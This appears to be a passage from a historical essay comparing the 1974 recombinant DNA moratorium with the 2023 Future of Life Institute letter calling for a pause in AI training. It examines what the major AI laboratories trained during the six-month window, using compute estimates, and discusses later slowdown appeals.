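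The violation did not become public until September. If a laboratory in a famous department could keep a breach of written federal rules out of the news for six months, another might have kept quiet about ignoring the voluntary request of 1974. But the insulin story did come out, and no similar story about the autumn of 1974 has emerged in the half century since.

### The Soviet weapons programme

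The signers of the 1974 letter addressed scientists throughout the world, but the Soviet government had already decided to use the new genetics for weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places that decision between 1969 and 1971. He gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the party leadership that the country needed the new biotechnology for its defence, modelling his letter on a physicist's memorandum to Stalin about nuclear weapons. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said the leadership would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several scientists from the programme thought that he cared little for weapons and wanted money for Soviet biology.

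A top-secret Soviet edict of 1971 gave the military use of biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that would do much of the work. The government formally established Biopreparat on 24 April 1974, one week after Berg's group met in David Baltimore's office.

The Soviet planners wanted something close to what the signers feared. Soviet scientists had long used traditional breeding and selection to look for germs that would resist antibiotics or evade vaccines. Leitenberg (2014) told a committee of the US Congress, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that after 1972 they were to pursue the same aims with molecular genetics. Using a plasmid to put a new resistance gene into a disease-causing bacterium is a Type 1 experiment.

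Neither author dates such an experiment in a Soviet laboratory to the months between July 1974 and February 1975, and there are reasons to doubt that one took place. Soviet biology was well behind the West's, which was why Ovchinnikov wanted the money. Even in 1990, by Leitenberg's account, the stockpiled weapons still contained ordinary, genetically unmodified strains. But the official documents from the period remain secret, and the former employees who later talked had not held high enough clearances to know everything. The two authors also wrote the standard history of the programme together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent researchers would be.

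No laboratory that published its work is known to have broken the moratorium, but it is too strong to say that the moratorium was universally observed, because Soviet weapons scientists may not have observed it. If they could not yet splice genes, they had nothing to refrain from, so they neither broke the moratorium nor kept it. If they could, it is hard to believe that a letter from eleven Americans would have stopped them. Their government had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and was already building up the weapons programme that the treaty forbade.

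Berg told Grace that people often suspected the Russians, and sometimes the Americans, of weapons research, but that scientists felt they had little useful to say about it. The organisers kept weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, but one of the conference's working groups called for a treaty against military use. Baltimore later wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ask whether the existing convention would cover such use.

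### How the moratorium ended

The moratorium ended at Asilomar on 27 February 1975, just over seven months after the letter appeared in *Nature*. The organisers had decided against a vote because they thought they would lose it, and planned to present the conclusions to the Academy as their own report.

On the last evening of the conference, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt anyone. Berg recalled that a number of his colleagues turned pale. The next day Sydney Brenner, a British organiser, asked for a vote after all. Berg called for a show of hands paragraph by paragraph, and never more than five or six people voted against.

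The agreement may have been less solid than it seemed. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained that the participants had voted for a document without knowing its final wording, partly so they could go home. Robert Sinsheimer, an American biologist, thought the published report differed from the draft in several important ways. Cohen said people who disagreed were afraid to say so.

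The participants also ended the moratorium without the evidence the signers had hoped for. Nobody had measured the hazards in the meantime, and Berg later admitted that there were few data on which to base a scientific judgment. The participants therefore relied on estimates when they proposed precautions.

The organisers published the result in *Science* on 6 June 1975 as *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). They continued the ban on cloning toxin genes, which had been part of Type 1. They also deferred two new kinds of work, cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. Scientists could again put animal virus DNA into bacteria, but only in well-contained laboratories and with bacteria shown to grow poorly outside them. Curtiss and others still had to develop such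 bacteria, which helps to explain why Watson remembered a two-year delay.

At its first meeting, the day after the conference, the NIH's committee proposed that the Asilomar recommendations serve as rules until it had written its own, which took sixteen months. In July 1975 the committee met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and overrode a draft by one of its subcommittees. Critics said the new version weakened the safety measures, and 48 biologists, led by Richard Goldstein of Harvard Medical School, petitioned the NIH against it. The committee then reviewed several drafts and held public hearings. The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976, according to one of the accounts that Grace quotes. The National Library of Medicine gives the date as July, which is probably when they were officially published.

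The guidelines were conditions of NIH grants, so they did not bind companies or anyone else without federal money. Berg told Grace that industry nevertheless followed them more closely than almost any university. He thought a company with a factory in a residential area could not risk the neighbours finding out that it had ignored the rules.

Some of the public thought the guidelines were too weak. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, banned recombinant DNA research in the city, first for three months and then for six. Singer had testified in favour of the guidelines. The council appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists, and lifted the ban early in 1977.

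## What laboratories did after the 2023 letter

No leading laboratory is known to have agreed to the pause, and Google almost certainly spent part of the six-month window, from 22 March to 22 September 2023, training a model that was probably larger than GPT-4. The evidence has several gaps because AI companies did not have to disclose their training runs. It consists of executives' statements, release dates and outside estimates of training compute.

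### The mistake about GPT-5

In the text that reporters first received, the institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". *Wired* quoted that phrase on 29 March in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. By that night the institute had removed the phrase, and the magazine had added a statement from OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong that the company was not training GPT-5.

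The institute may have picked up the claim from financial analysts. The Decoder (2023) noted that OpenAI's denial conflicted with a February analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley.

Altman responded on 13 April, over a video link to an event at MIT. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as saying that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 "and won't for some time", and according to Gizmodo he called the letter "sort of silly" for suggesting otherwise. He also complained that the institute had left out the safety problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

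Altman's complaint about nuance was fair, since the final text gave no threshold. But the mistake about GPT-5 helped him, because he could correct a false claim about his company instead of answering the request. The institute still wanted to know whether OpenAI would refrain from starting a larger training run before 22 September. Altman's statement that it "won't for some time" came close to a yes, but he offered it as a correction and promised nothing.

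### Altman's answer to the Senate

He gave a fuller answer on 16 May, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the official transcript, records Senator Josh Hawley asking the three witnesses whether they supported a six-month moratorium.

Altman said that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for the next six months, until mid-November, about eight weeks after the letter's proposed pause would have ended. He said that "the frame of the letter is wrong" and that he preferred audits and safety standards that a model had to pass before training. He was not sure what companies should do after a six-month pause, and wondered whether they would pause for another six. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and need to stop, but said this had not happened yet. When Hawley pressed him, he said that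 OpenAI saw no reason not to train the next model.

Earlier in the hearing, Altman had given some of the detail he found missing from the letter. He wanted a new agency to license any project above a certain level of capability, and he called for safety tests and independent audits. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but that he preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

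These proposals were more specific than the letter about what a regulator should look for, but less clear about when a company should stop. Altman told Hawley that models should meet standards before training, but the tests he had described to another senator came before deployment. Until Congress created the proposed agency, his position left OpenAI free to start a larger training run.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of the AI industry, was the only witness who had signed the letter. He corrected Hawley, who had described the request as a halt to all AI development, but said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". The moratorium he cared about was on releasing systems to something like 100 million people without outside review. He did not press Altman to stop training, and said he did not know that anyone needed to pause the training of GPT-5. The third witness,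 Christina Montgomery of IBM, doubted that a pause was practical.

### Whether OpenAI held back

As far as anyone outside the company knows, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 during the proposed pause. It seems to have planned the gap before it heard of the letter, so the gap probably shouldn't count as holding back.

On the day newspapers reported the letter, Wong denied that OpenAI was training GPT-5. The company is unlikely to have just cancelled such a run in response. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it on 14 March 2023, so the training must have ended by mid-September 2022, at least six months before the letter. Long gaps between models were not unusual for OpenAI. Sixteen months passed between the announcements of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 33 between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

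Two other remarks Altman made that spring help explain the wait. At the MIT event, he said he thought the industry was "at the end of the era" of giant models. He expected to improve models in other ways, as BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reported. He also told the Senate that OpenAI was so short of GPUs, the chips it used to train and run its models, that it would be better off if people used its products less. A large training run would have taken chips away from paying customers.

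As a chief executive facing calls for regulation, Altman had an interest in playing down his plans. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, warned in a headline that going small would not appease regulators. Altman's forecast also turned out badly, since OpenAI went on to train considerably larger models. But his account of GPT-5 fits what happened later. If OpenAI had secretly been training it in the spring of 2023, it would probably have released it long before August 2025. In June 2023 Altman was still saying that OpenAI had a lot of work to do before starting on GPT-5 and was "nowhere close".

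The letter may have had a small effect by getting Altman to tell senators publicly that he had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. That statement would have made it somewhat harder for him to change his mind in July, though nothing suggests that he wanted to.

On 28 May 2024, more than a year after the letter, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". It did not name the model or say how much compute the run would use. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its board had formed a safety and security committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and recommend improvements. Training therefore began before the committee did its work, although Altman had told Hawley a year earlier that safety standards should come before training.

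### What OpenAI may have trained instead

In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster model than GPT-4. Its knowledge extended to April 2023, compared with September 2021 for GPT-4, so OpenAI must have trained it on newer text after the date on the letter, most likely during the proposed pause. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it updated GPT-4 or trained a new model from scratch.

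Epoch AI lists GPT-4 Turbo as a separate model, which it does not usually do for releases built on top of an earlier one. It estimates the training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. These estimates are far too rough to show whether GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the letter's limit, if that limit is read as one on training compute. Epoch inferred the Turbo figure from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2.

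OpenAI's next model, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, probably took more compute to train than GPT-4. Epoch's low-precision estimate is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.8 times GPT-4's. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o in late 2023 and early 2024, after the six-month pause window. During the window, OpenAI appears to have improved and sold GPT-4, and may have done one new training run of about the same size.

### Google's answer, and Gemini

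Google made no comment when newspapers first reported the letter. Two days later, on 31 March, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, discussed it on the podcast Hard Fork. He said that thoughtful people were behind it and that their concern had merit, though he might not agree with everything in it. Mollman (2023) reported that he would not commit to a pause.

Google then sped up. On 20 April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to make faster progress. On 10 May, seven weeks into the window, it announced Gemini, a new family of models that it said was still in training, at its annual developers' conference. On 6 December it presented Gemini in three sizes and published test results for the largest, Ultra. The public got access to Ultra in February 2024.

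Google has not published the dates of Ultra's training run, but judging from these announcements, it is most likely by far that much of the run took place between 22 March and 22 September. If the run had begun after 22 September, Google would have had only 75 days before the December announcement to train the model, fine-tune it and run the tests, and training alone usually takes about three months or more for a model of this size. Google might instead have finished Ultra before 22 March, if its remark in May referred only to the smaller versions. But it would then have waited over eight months to announce a model that could compete with GPT-4, at a time when it was anxious to catch up.

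### Whether Gemini Ultra was larger than GPT-4

Epoch AI estimates Gemini Ultra's training compute at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4. It based the figure on what outsiders know about Google's hardware and an inference from benchmark scores, and labels it low-precision.

Gemini Ultra was probably a larger run than GPT-4, but outsiders cannot be certain. If the estimate for Ultra were too high by a factor of 2.2, the average error of Epoch's benchmark method, the true figure would be about 2.3 × 10²⁵, still slightly more than GPT-4's. If it were too high by a factor of five, about the worst error Epoch expects from the method, Ultra would have used half as much compute as GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure might also be wrong.

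In August 2023 SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, looked at the systems on which Google was training Gemini and predicted that the company would exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute by a factor of five before the end of the year. That would mean about 10²⁶ FLOP, twice Epoch's later estimate.

Google announced that Ultra had beaten the best earlier results on 30 of 32 common benchmarks. But on the tests in its comparison for which the older GPT-3.5 also had a score, Ultra averaged about 80 and GPT-4 about 79. Google seems to have used more than twice the compute for a model that scored only slightly higher on these tests.

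Google had not agreed to the pause and nobody outside could check whether it complied, so it never needed an excuse for its training run. SemiAnalysis could infer roughly what Google was doing from its chips, but not when the run began or how much compute the run had used by any given date. Google could have argued that it did not know the limit, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's compute secret. That would have been a weak excuse, since Google was plainly trying to match or beat GPT-4, and the institute had asked laboratories to stop runs already under way as well as new ones.

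Google could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 and wanted to, and it went ahead during the months when the institute had asked it to stop.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic is not known to have promised a pause. It released Claude 2 in July 2023, in the middle of the six-month pause the letter had requested. Claude 2 is not on Epoch's list of 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP in training, a little under half the estimate for GPT-4. It was therefore probably well within the letter's limit, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

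Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, is harder to classify. Epoch estimates that it was trained with about three-quarters of GPT-4's compute, and notes that the two are known to be similar. Anthropic gave August 2023 as the end date of the model's training data, so it cannot have finished the run before then and may have started it in the last weeks of the window. The request might have covered such a run, depending on how one measured power and whose estimate one used.

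On 19 September 2023, three days before the window closed, Anthropic published a policy on scaling up its models, in which it committed to pause training if a model's dangerous capabilities exceeded what the company's safety measures could handle. Anthropic did not present the policy as a reply to the letter, and the policy did not require it to stop anything at the time. Still, it was closer to the institute's idea than anything the other large developers did. It resembled the pause Altman had described to the Senate, in which a company stops when it finds a problem rather than on a set date.

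Meta did not promise a pause either, and LeCun had rejected the letter. The company gives January to July 2023 as the training period for Llama 2, its main language model of that year. The largest version had 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on two trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

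6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 4% of GPT-4's estimated compute. The rule ignores some overheads, but no plausible correction would bring Llama 2 near the limit. Meta had no need to stop the run, and nothing suggests it kept the model small because of the letter. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch's estimate.

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. These included testing their systems before release, but the companies did not agree to stop training any of them.

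### Stability AI and xAI

Two signers were running their own AI companies during the proposed pause, or were about to. On 19 April, four weeks after the letter's date, Emad Mostaque's Stability AI released StableLM, a set of language models with three billion and seven billion parameters.

This was not hypocritical, since the institute had not asked anyone to stop work on models of that size. Mostaque honoured the request without having to give anything up. By the rule of thumb for Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters would use about a tenth as much compute as one with 70 billion trained on the same amount of text, or well under 1% of GPT-4's. Stability's image models were small too. Epoch reports that even Stable Diffusion 3, which the company announced in 2024, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train.

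Musk is a more interesting case because he was trying to build a competitor to GPT-4. In mid-April he announced on television that he would create a chatbot called TruthGPT. He introduced xAI in July, and the company then trained a prototype with 33 billion parameters. xAI finished the initial training of its first released model, Grok-1, in October, so it probably began that run during the window or just after it. Epoch reviewed xAI's releases exhaustively, and neither model is on its list.

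xAI probably trained nothing that the letter covered during the six months. It was not yet able to, since it was still hiring a team and installing chips. Musk used that time to prepare for the kind of training run he had asked others to stop. Epoch estimates that Grok-2, from August 2024, used 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1.4 times GPT-4's compute, and that Grok-3, from February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4's.

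Whether that contradicts Musk's signature depends on what one thinks would have ended the pause. If six months were enough, xAI was free to train any model from 22 September 2023. If laboratories had to wait for shared safety protocols with outside auditors, xAI ignored a condition Musk had publicly supported, because no such protocols were in place.

In November 2023 Inflection, an AI developer co-founded by Reid Hoffman, announced Inflection-2 and, unusually, published the amount of compute used to train it, 10²⁵ FLOP. The run was about half the size of GPT-4's by Epoch's estimate, so Inflection stayed within the letter's request even though Hoffman had scorned it. Inflection probably did so because it lacked the chips for a larger run.

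### The window laboratory by laboratory

The last column gives each run's compute as a multiple of GPT-4's, which is estimated at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The figures for OpenAI, Google and Claude 3 Opus are based on Epoch AI's low-precision estimates. "Below 0.5" means that the model is not on Epoch's list of models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Laboratory | Public answer to the letter | Training between 22 March and 22 September 2023 | Compute (GPT-4 = 1) |
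|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman rejected the letter's approach, but said GPT-5 was not in training | No GPT-5 run. Probably GPT-4 Turbo, though whether as a new run is unknown | About 1, if it was a new run (estimate) |
| Google and DeepMind | Pichai would not commit to a pause | Gemini Ultra, almost certainly in part. Exact dates unknown | About 2.4 (estimate) |
| Anthropic | No known commitment | Claude 2, or its final stages. Possibly the start of Claude 3 Opus | Claude 2 below 0.5 (estimate). Claude 3 Opus about 0.8 (estimate) |
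| Meta | No known commitment. LeCun rejected the letter | Llama 2, until July | About 0.04 (calculated from Meta's figures) |
| xAI | Musk signed before he announced the company | A 33-billion-parameter prototype, and probably part of Grok-1 | Below 0.5 (estimate) |
| Stability AI | Mostaque signed and called for a pause | Small language and image models | Below 0.01 (estimate) |

Four of the six laboratories probably stayed below GPT-4's compute for the whole window, but this doesn't show that they paused. Meta, xAI and Stability AI were training their largest language models to date, or close to it, and those models were smaller than GPT-4. Google is the only laboratory known to have had a run in progress that was probably over the limit, and it did not stop.

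The table omits Microsoft because it relied mainly on OpenAI's models, and Chinese developers because there is no evidence of a run of this size in China during the window. Epoch's list includes several Chinese models at GPT-4's scale, but all came out later.

### The verdicts at six months and one year

The Future of Life Institute did not claim success. In its press release of 21 September 2023, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, Anthony Aguirre complained that companies were "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems. He said the companies admitted that a pause might be needed but were unable or unwilling to say when or how it might happen.

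Eight prominent signers contributed statements, and none suggested that a laboratory had stopped training. Bengio, Russell and Danielle Allen, a political scientist, were pleased that governments had begun to pay attention. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, wrote that the signers had wanted to see how people responded and that the public's concern had astonished him. Marcus, the gloomiest, pointed out that no new laws had passed and that no major company had committed to disclosing its training data.

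The institute's next assessment was harsher. In *The Pause Letter*, an article for the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. The institute titled its newsletter that month *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* and answered mainly by pointing to new laws and political meetings.

Aguirre was campaigning for regulation, so it suited him to describe companies as out of control. But he was also admitting that his own organisation's main request had failed, which makes the verdict easier to believe. His claim that the companies had sped up is less well supported. He cited their vast spending on training infrastructure, a fair sign of what they intended to do next, but named no training runs and gave no compute figures. Gemini Ultra, which Google had released the month before, would have been his best example.

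Aguirre also criticised companies that took safety seriously, arguing that they had chosen to experiment aggressively and consider a pause only once their experiments became "manifestly dangerous". Altman had outlined this approach to the Senate, and a critic could describe Anthropic's policy the same way. Anthropic could have answered that its tests were meant to detect danger before it became manifest. The events of those six months did not settle whether a company can recognise a dangerous model soon enough to stop.

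No laboratory is known to have said that it paused because of the letter. OpenAI came closest. When asked about the letter, its chief executive told a Senate subcommittee that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, but in the same answer he rejected the reasoning behind the request. The training pauses that companies announced in 2026 had other causes.

### From GPT-4 to 33 models

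By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It gives compute figures for 25 of them, and 14 are higher than GPT-4's. Those 14 models come from seven developers, including two in China, ByteDance and Zhipu. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Fortune, 2025), and it had to bring back its older model after complaints. Altman, who had said in April 2023 that the era of giant models was ending, now predicted that OpenAI would need to spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

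## Explaining the different outcomes

Most biologists who could have done the deferred experiments in 1974 apparently waited. Nobody has identified an AI company that stopped a training run in 2023 because the Future of Life Institute asked it to. At least six differences between the letters could explain the different outcomes, and each leads to a prediction about which laboratories would have held back.

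### Control, and the size of the request

If the signers' control over their own laboratories explains the outcomes, laboratories whose heads signed should have held back, and others need not have. The signers of both letters fit that prediction. Berg, Cohen and Boyer promised to defer certain experiments of their own, while none of the prominent signers of 2023 had a training run above GPT-4's scale to stop. But this control cannot explain why scientists who never signed also waited in 1974, as some of the people who had asked Cohen for his plasmid seem to have done. Cohen's control of the plasmid supply may explain part of that, because other laboratories needed the plasmid. The prominent signers of 2023 did not supply the chips that a large training run requires.

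A narrow request should fare better than a wide one because a laboratory that agrees to it can carry on with most of its work. Hogness signed in 1974 and went on splicing fruit-fly DNA. The 2023 request was narrow in that it covered few developers. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in its FAQ that it concerned only "frontier runs by the largest of AI development efforts". But it asked those companies to pause the project they cared about most, their next large run.

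Cohen and Boyer's change of mind is the best evidence that the breadth of a request matters. They had been ready to publicly oppose the first, wider version, but signed the narrower one three months later. The people, the funder and the state of the science had hardly changed, so they probably signed because of the new wording. But this is evidence from only two signatories, and getting a signature is easier than changing what strangers do in their laboratories.

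### Backing, and a date for the end

If backing from a funder or an academy matters, laboratories that depend on the backer would be expected to comply, and others to feel free to ignore the request. The 1974 record mostly fits this prediction. American applicants had to get past NIH reviewers who had been flagging tumour-virus proposals, the British Medical Research Council instructed its own staff to comply, and Soviet weapons scientists answered to a government that wanted the forbidden work done. In 2023 nobody who paid for large training runs asked the companies to stop them. The response to the later NIH guidelines fits less well, since by Berg's account companies followed them closely even though they had no NIH grants to lose.

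A scheduled meeting should make people more willing to wait, because they can see when the wait will end. The biologists promised an international meeting early the following year and held it in February. The institute set a minimum length for its pause but planned no meeting, and Altman told senators that he was not sure what companies should do after the six months. He might have raised another objection if the institute had answered that one. Watson's complaints about the open-ended delay suggest that the biologists' promise may have reassured people less than it seems in hindsight.

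Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, a critical history of Asilomar-style conferences, point out that the biologists stopped work so that experts could meet, whereas the institute's AI experts met in 2017, years before the call for a pause. By the time of that call, the principles already existed, and the companies had no occasion to agree on anything stricter.

### The cost of waiting, and the number of competitors

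Laboratories with the least to lose should be the most willing to wait. A biologist in 1974 lost some months on two kinds of experiment and could still make the discovery afterwards, provided her rivals waited too. In 2023 OpenAI, which was in the lead, did not train GPT-5, while Google, which was trying to catch up, continued work on Gemini. OpenAI had apparently settled its plans before the letter, so although this difference fits the expected pattern, OpenAI's behaviour shows only that restraint is easy when a laboratory loses nothing by it.

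Most writers favour commercial pressure as the explanation. Tegmark told the Guardian in September 2023 that the companies had not stopped because they were in a "race to the bottom". Berg had warned in 2008, in a passage that Blue and Hogan quote, that once corporate scientists dominate a field it is "simply too late" for researchers to find common cause with the public about regulation. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* and the Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* both contrast the universities of the 1970s with companies that hide how they train their models. The contrast is not absolute, since Stanford applied for its gene-splicing patent during the moratorium. But profiting from that patent did not require a Type 1 or Type 2 experiment, whereas the AI companies hoped to sell more powerful models.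 Commercial pressure is hard to test separately from the other explanations because it works through them. It makes waiting expensive, replaces a public funder with investors, and gives rivals a reason to distrust one another.

The number of competitors does not explain the different outcomes. The institute was addressing probably about five companies, while biologists in at least three countries could splice genes by the end of 1974. If each additional competitor makes agreement harder, as is usually argued, because everybody has to trust one more stranger, the AI companies should have found it easier to agree. The journalist Michael Rogers (2023), in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, writes of hundreds of companies doing AI research, but hardly any of them could have trained a system more powerful than GPT-4. The five companies lacked the biologists' habit of publishing their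 work, which let each laboratory find out roughly what the others were doing.

### Why two cases cannot separate the explanations

Of the six explanations, the number of competitors would predict the opposite of what happened. The other five can each be reduced to a yes or a no. The 1974 letter gets a yes on control, narrowness, backing, a promised meeting and a small loss from waiting. The 2023 letter gets a no on all five, if its narrowness is judged by how much it asked of the companies it covered.

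The rule "laboratories hold back when the signers control the work" fits both letters. So does "laboratories hold back when the signers control the work and a funder supports them", and so do the rules built from every other combination of the five conditions, 2⁵ − 1 = 31 in all. Reading more about 1974 and 2023 would not help much to choose between them, because all five conditions were present in 1974 and absent in 2023.

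A third case can help if it separates factors that occurred together in 1974. If a laboratory held back even though no funder or academy backed the request, that would rule out the 16 of the 31 combinations that include backing. The appeals and pauses of 2025 and 2026 are useful for this reason, although none is a clean test.

### Whether the letter was meant to be obeyed

A defender of the 2023 letter can object that compliance is the wrong measure, because the institute wanted a debate and got one. Tegmark made this argument himself on the day the six months ran out, in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his main goal had been to let people question the pace of AI without fear of being called Luddites, and that the response had overwhelmed him.

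The letter reads as a request meant to be obeyed, since the Future of Life Institute asked for an immediate pause that outsiders could verify. In its FAQ of 31 March, the institute wrote that its "central hope" was that the companies racing each other would pause and coordinate. It also wrote that the letter could help "channel the political will" for slower reforms, so the institute was publicly pursuing both aims from the start.

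What the institute wrote in March is better evidence of its aims than what Tegmark remembered in September, by which time it was clear that the companies had not stopped. He may still be right about his own expectations. Many of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not expect a pause either, and people often ask sincerely for things they do not expect to get. Tegmark also still wanted a pause, and later in the same interview he hoped that politicians would impose safety standards, which he said would "cause there to be a pause". He was now looking to governments, which the letter had named as its second resort, but no government has imposed a pause on training either.

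The letter can therefore be judged as a campaign by the debate it started, but finding out whether laboratories stop when outsiders ask them to still requires looking at what the laboratories did. The institute invited this second question when it cited the biologists as its precedent, because they had written to colleagues whom they meant to stop.

### What the hearings and laws owe to the letter

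The Future of Life Institute has published two lists of developments that followed the letter. The first, from September 2023, included a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls in which Americans favoured a slowdown. Six months later, Aguirre added Biden's executive order, the passage of the AI Act, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries at a British summit committed to cooperate on safe AI. Neither list names an official who credits the letter for a decision.

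UNESCO made the clearest direct use of the letter. According to the institute, the agency cited it when urging its member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. The principles already existed, so the letter gave UNESCO an occasion to press for something it already wanted.

The letter also had some influence on the Senate hearing of May 2023, where Hawley asked the witnesses about its call for a pause. However, Altman attracted the most attention, and senators curious about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, would probably have invited him anyway. Tegmark's claim that politicians now felt "so comfortable asking questions about this" is more plausible than the idea that the letter led to the hearing.

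The letter had the least influence on the EU's law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the institute's FAQ, published nine days after the letter, listed it among the measures the institute had supported. The letter may have helped those who wanted to add duties for the largest models while the European Parliament was revising the draft, which it passed in June 2023. Biden's order, with its reporting rule for large training runs, is closer to what the letter proposed. But OpenAI had already raised the idea of limits on compute, so the resemblance does not show that the White House got the idea from the letter.

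Other events that spring also drew attention to the dangers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading computer scientist, left Google on 1 May to speak freely about them, as Quartz noted. At the end of the month, the heads of the leading laboratories signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Polls do not help separate the letter's influence from that of these events. Tegmark cited one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but a single poll taken after the letter cannot measure a change in opinion. The letter probably made the debate happen sooner and made it more respectable to suggest slowing down.

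### New appeals in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the institute tried again with a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures and a bipartisan coalition. The 2023 letter had named an existing model to compare against, but nobody had built a superintelligence, so a company could always say that its next model was not one. No leading laboratory is known to have changed its plans because of the new statement.

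The next large appeal came from inside the companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported its launch on 28 July 2026 with signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement's own page, later listed 1,171 signers. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, who had far more power over large training runs than anyone known to have signed the 2023 letter.

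The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. They did not promise to stop anything. They said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development, but they wrote only that society "may need the option to buy time". One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

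In September, Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had already done. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the start moved from November to January, and Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay.

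Among the AI cases, this delay comes closest to what Berg did, because someone who controlled the work put it off over a danger that had not yet materialised and asked others to slow down too. However, Berg stopped first and appealed to others later, while Amodei announced the delay eleven weeks after his first essay. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for the original schedule. The company benefited from looking careful while it was lobbying for a law, though it also risked losing ground to rivals.

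Critics thought the steps were inadequate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing towards superintelligence and that its safety standards were "woefully inadequate", even if others copied them. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, replied that laws were better than blog posts. Amodei called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

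### The companies' own pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy on scaling up models and dropped its pledge to stop if its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

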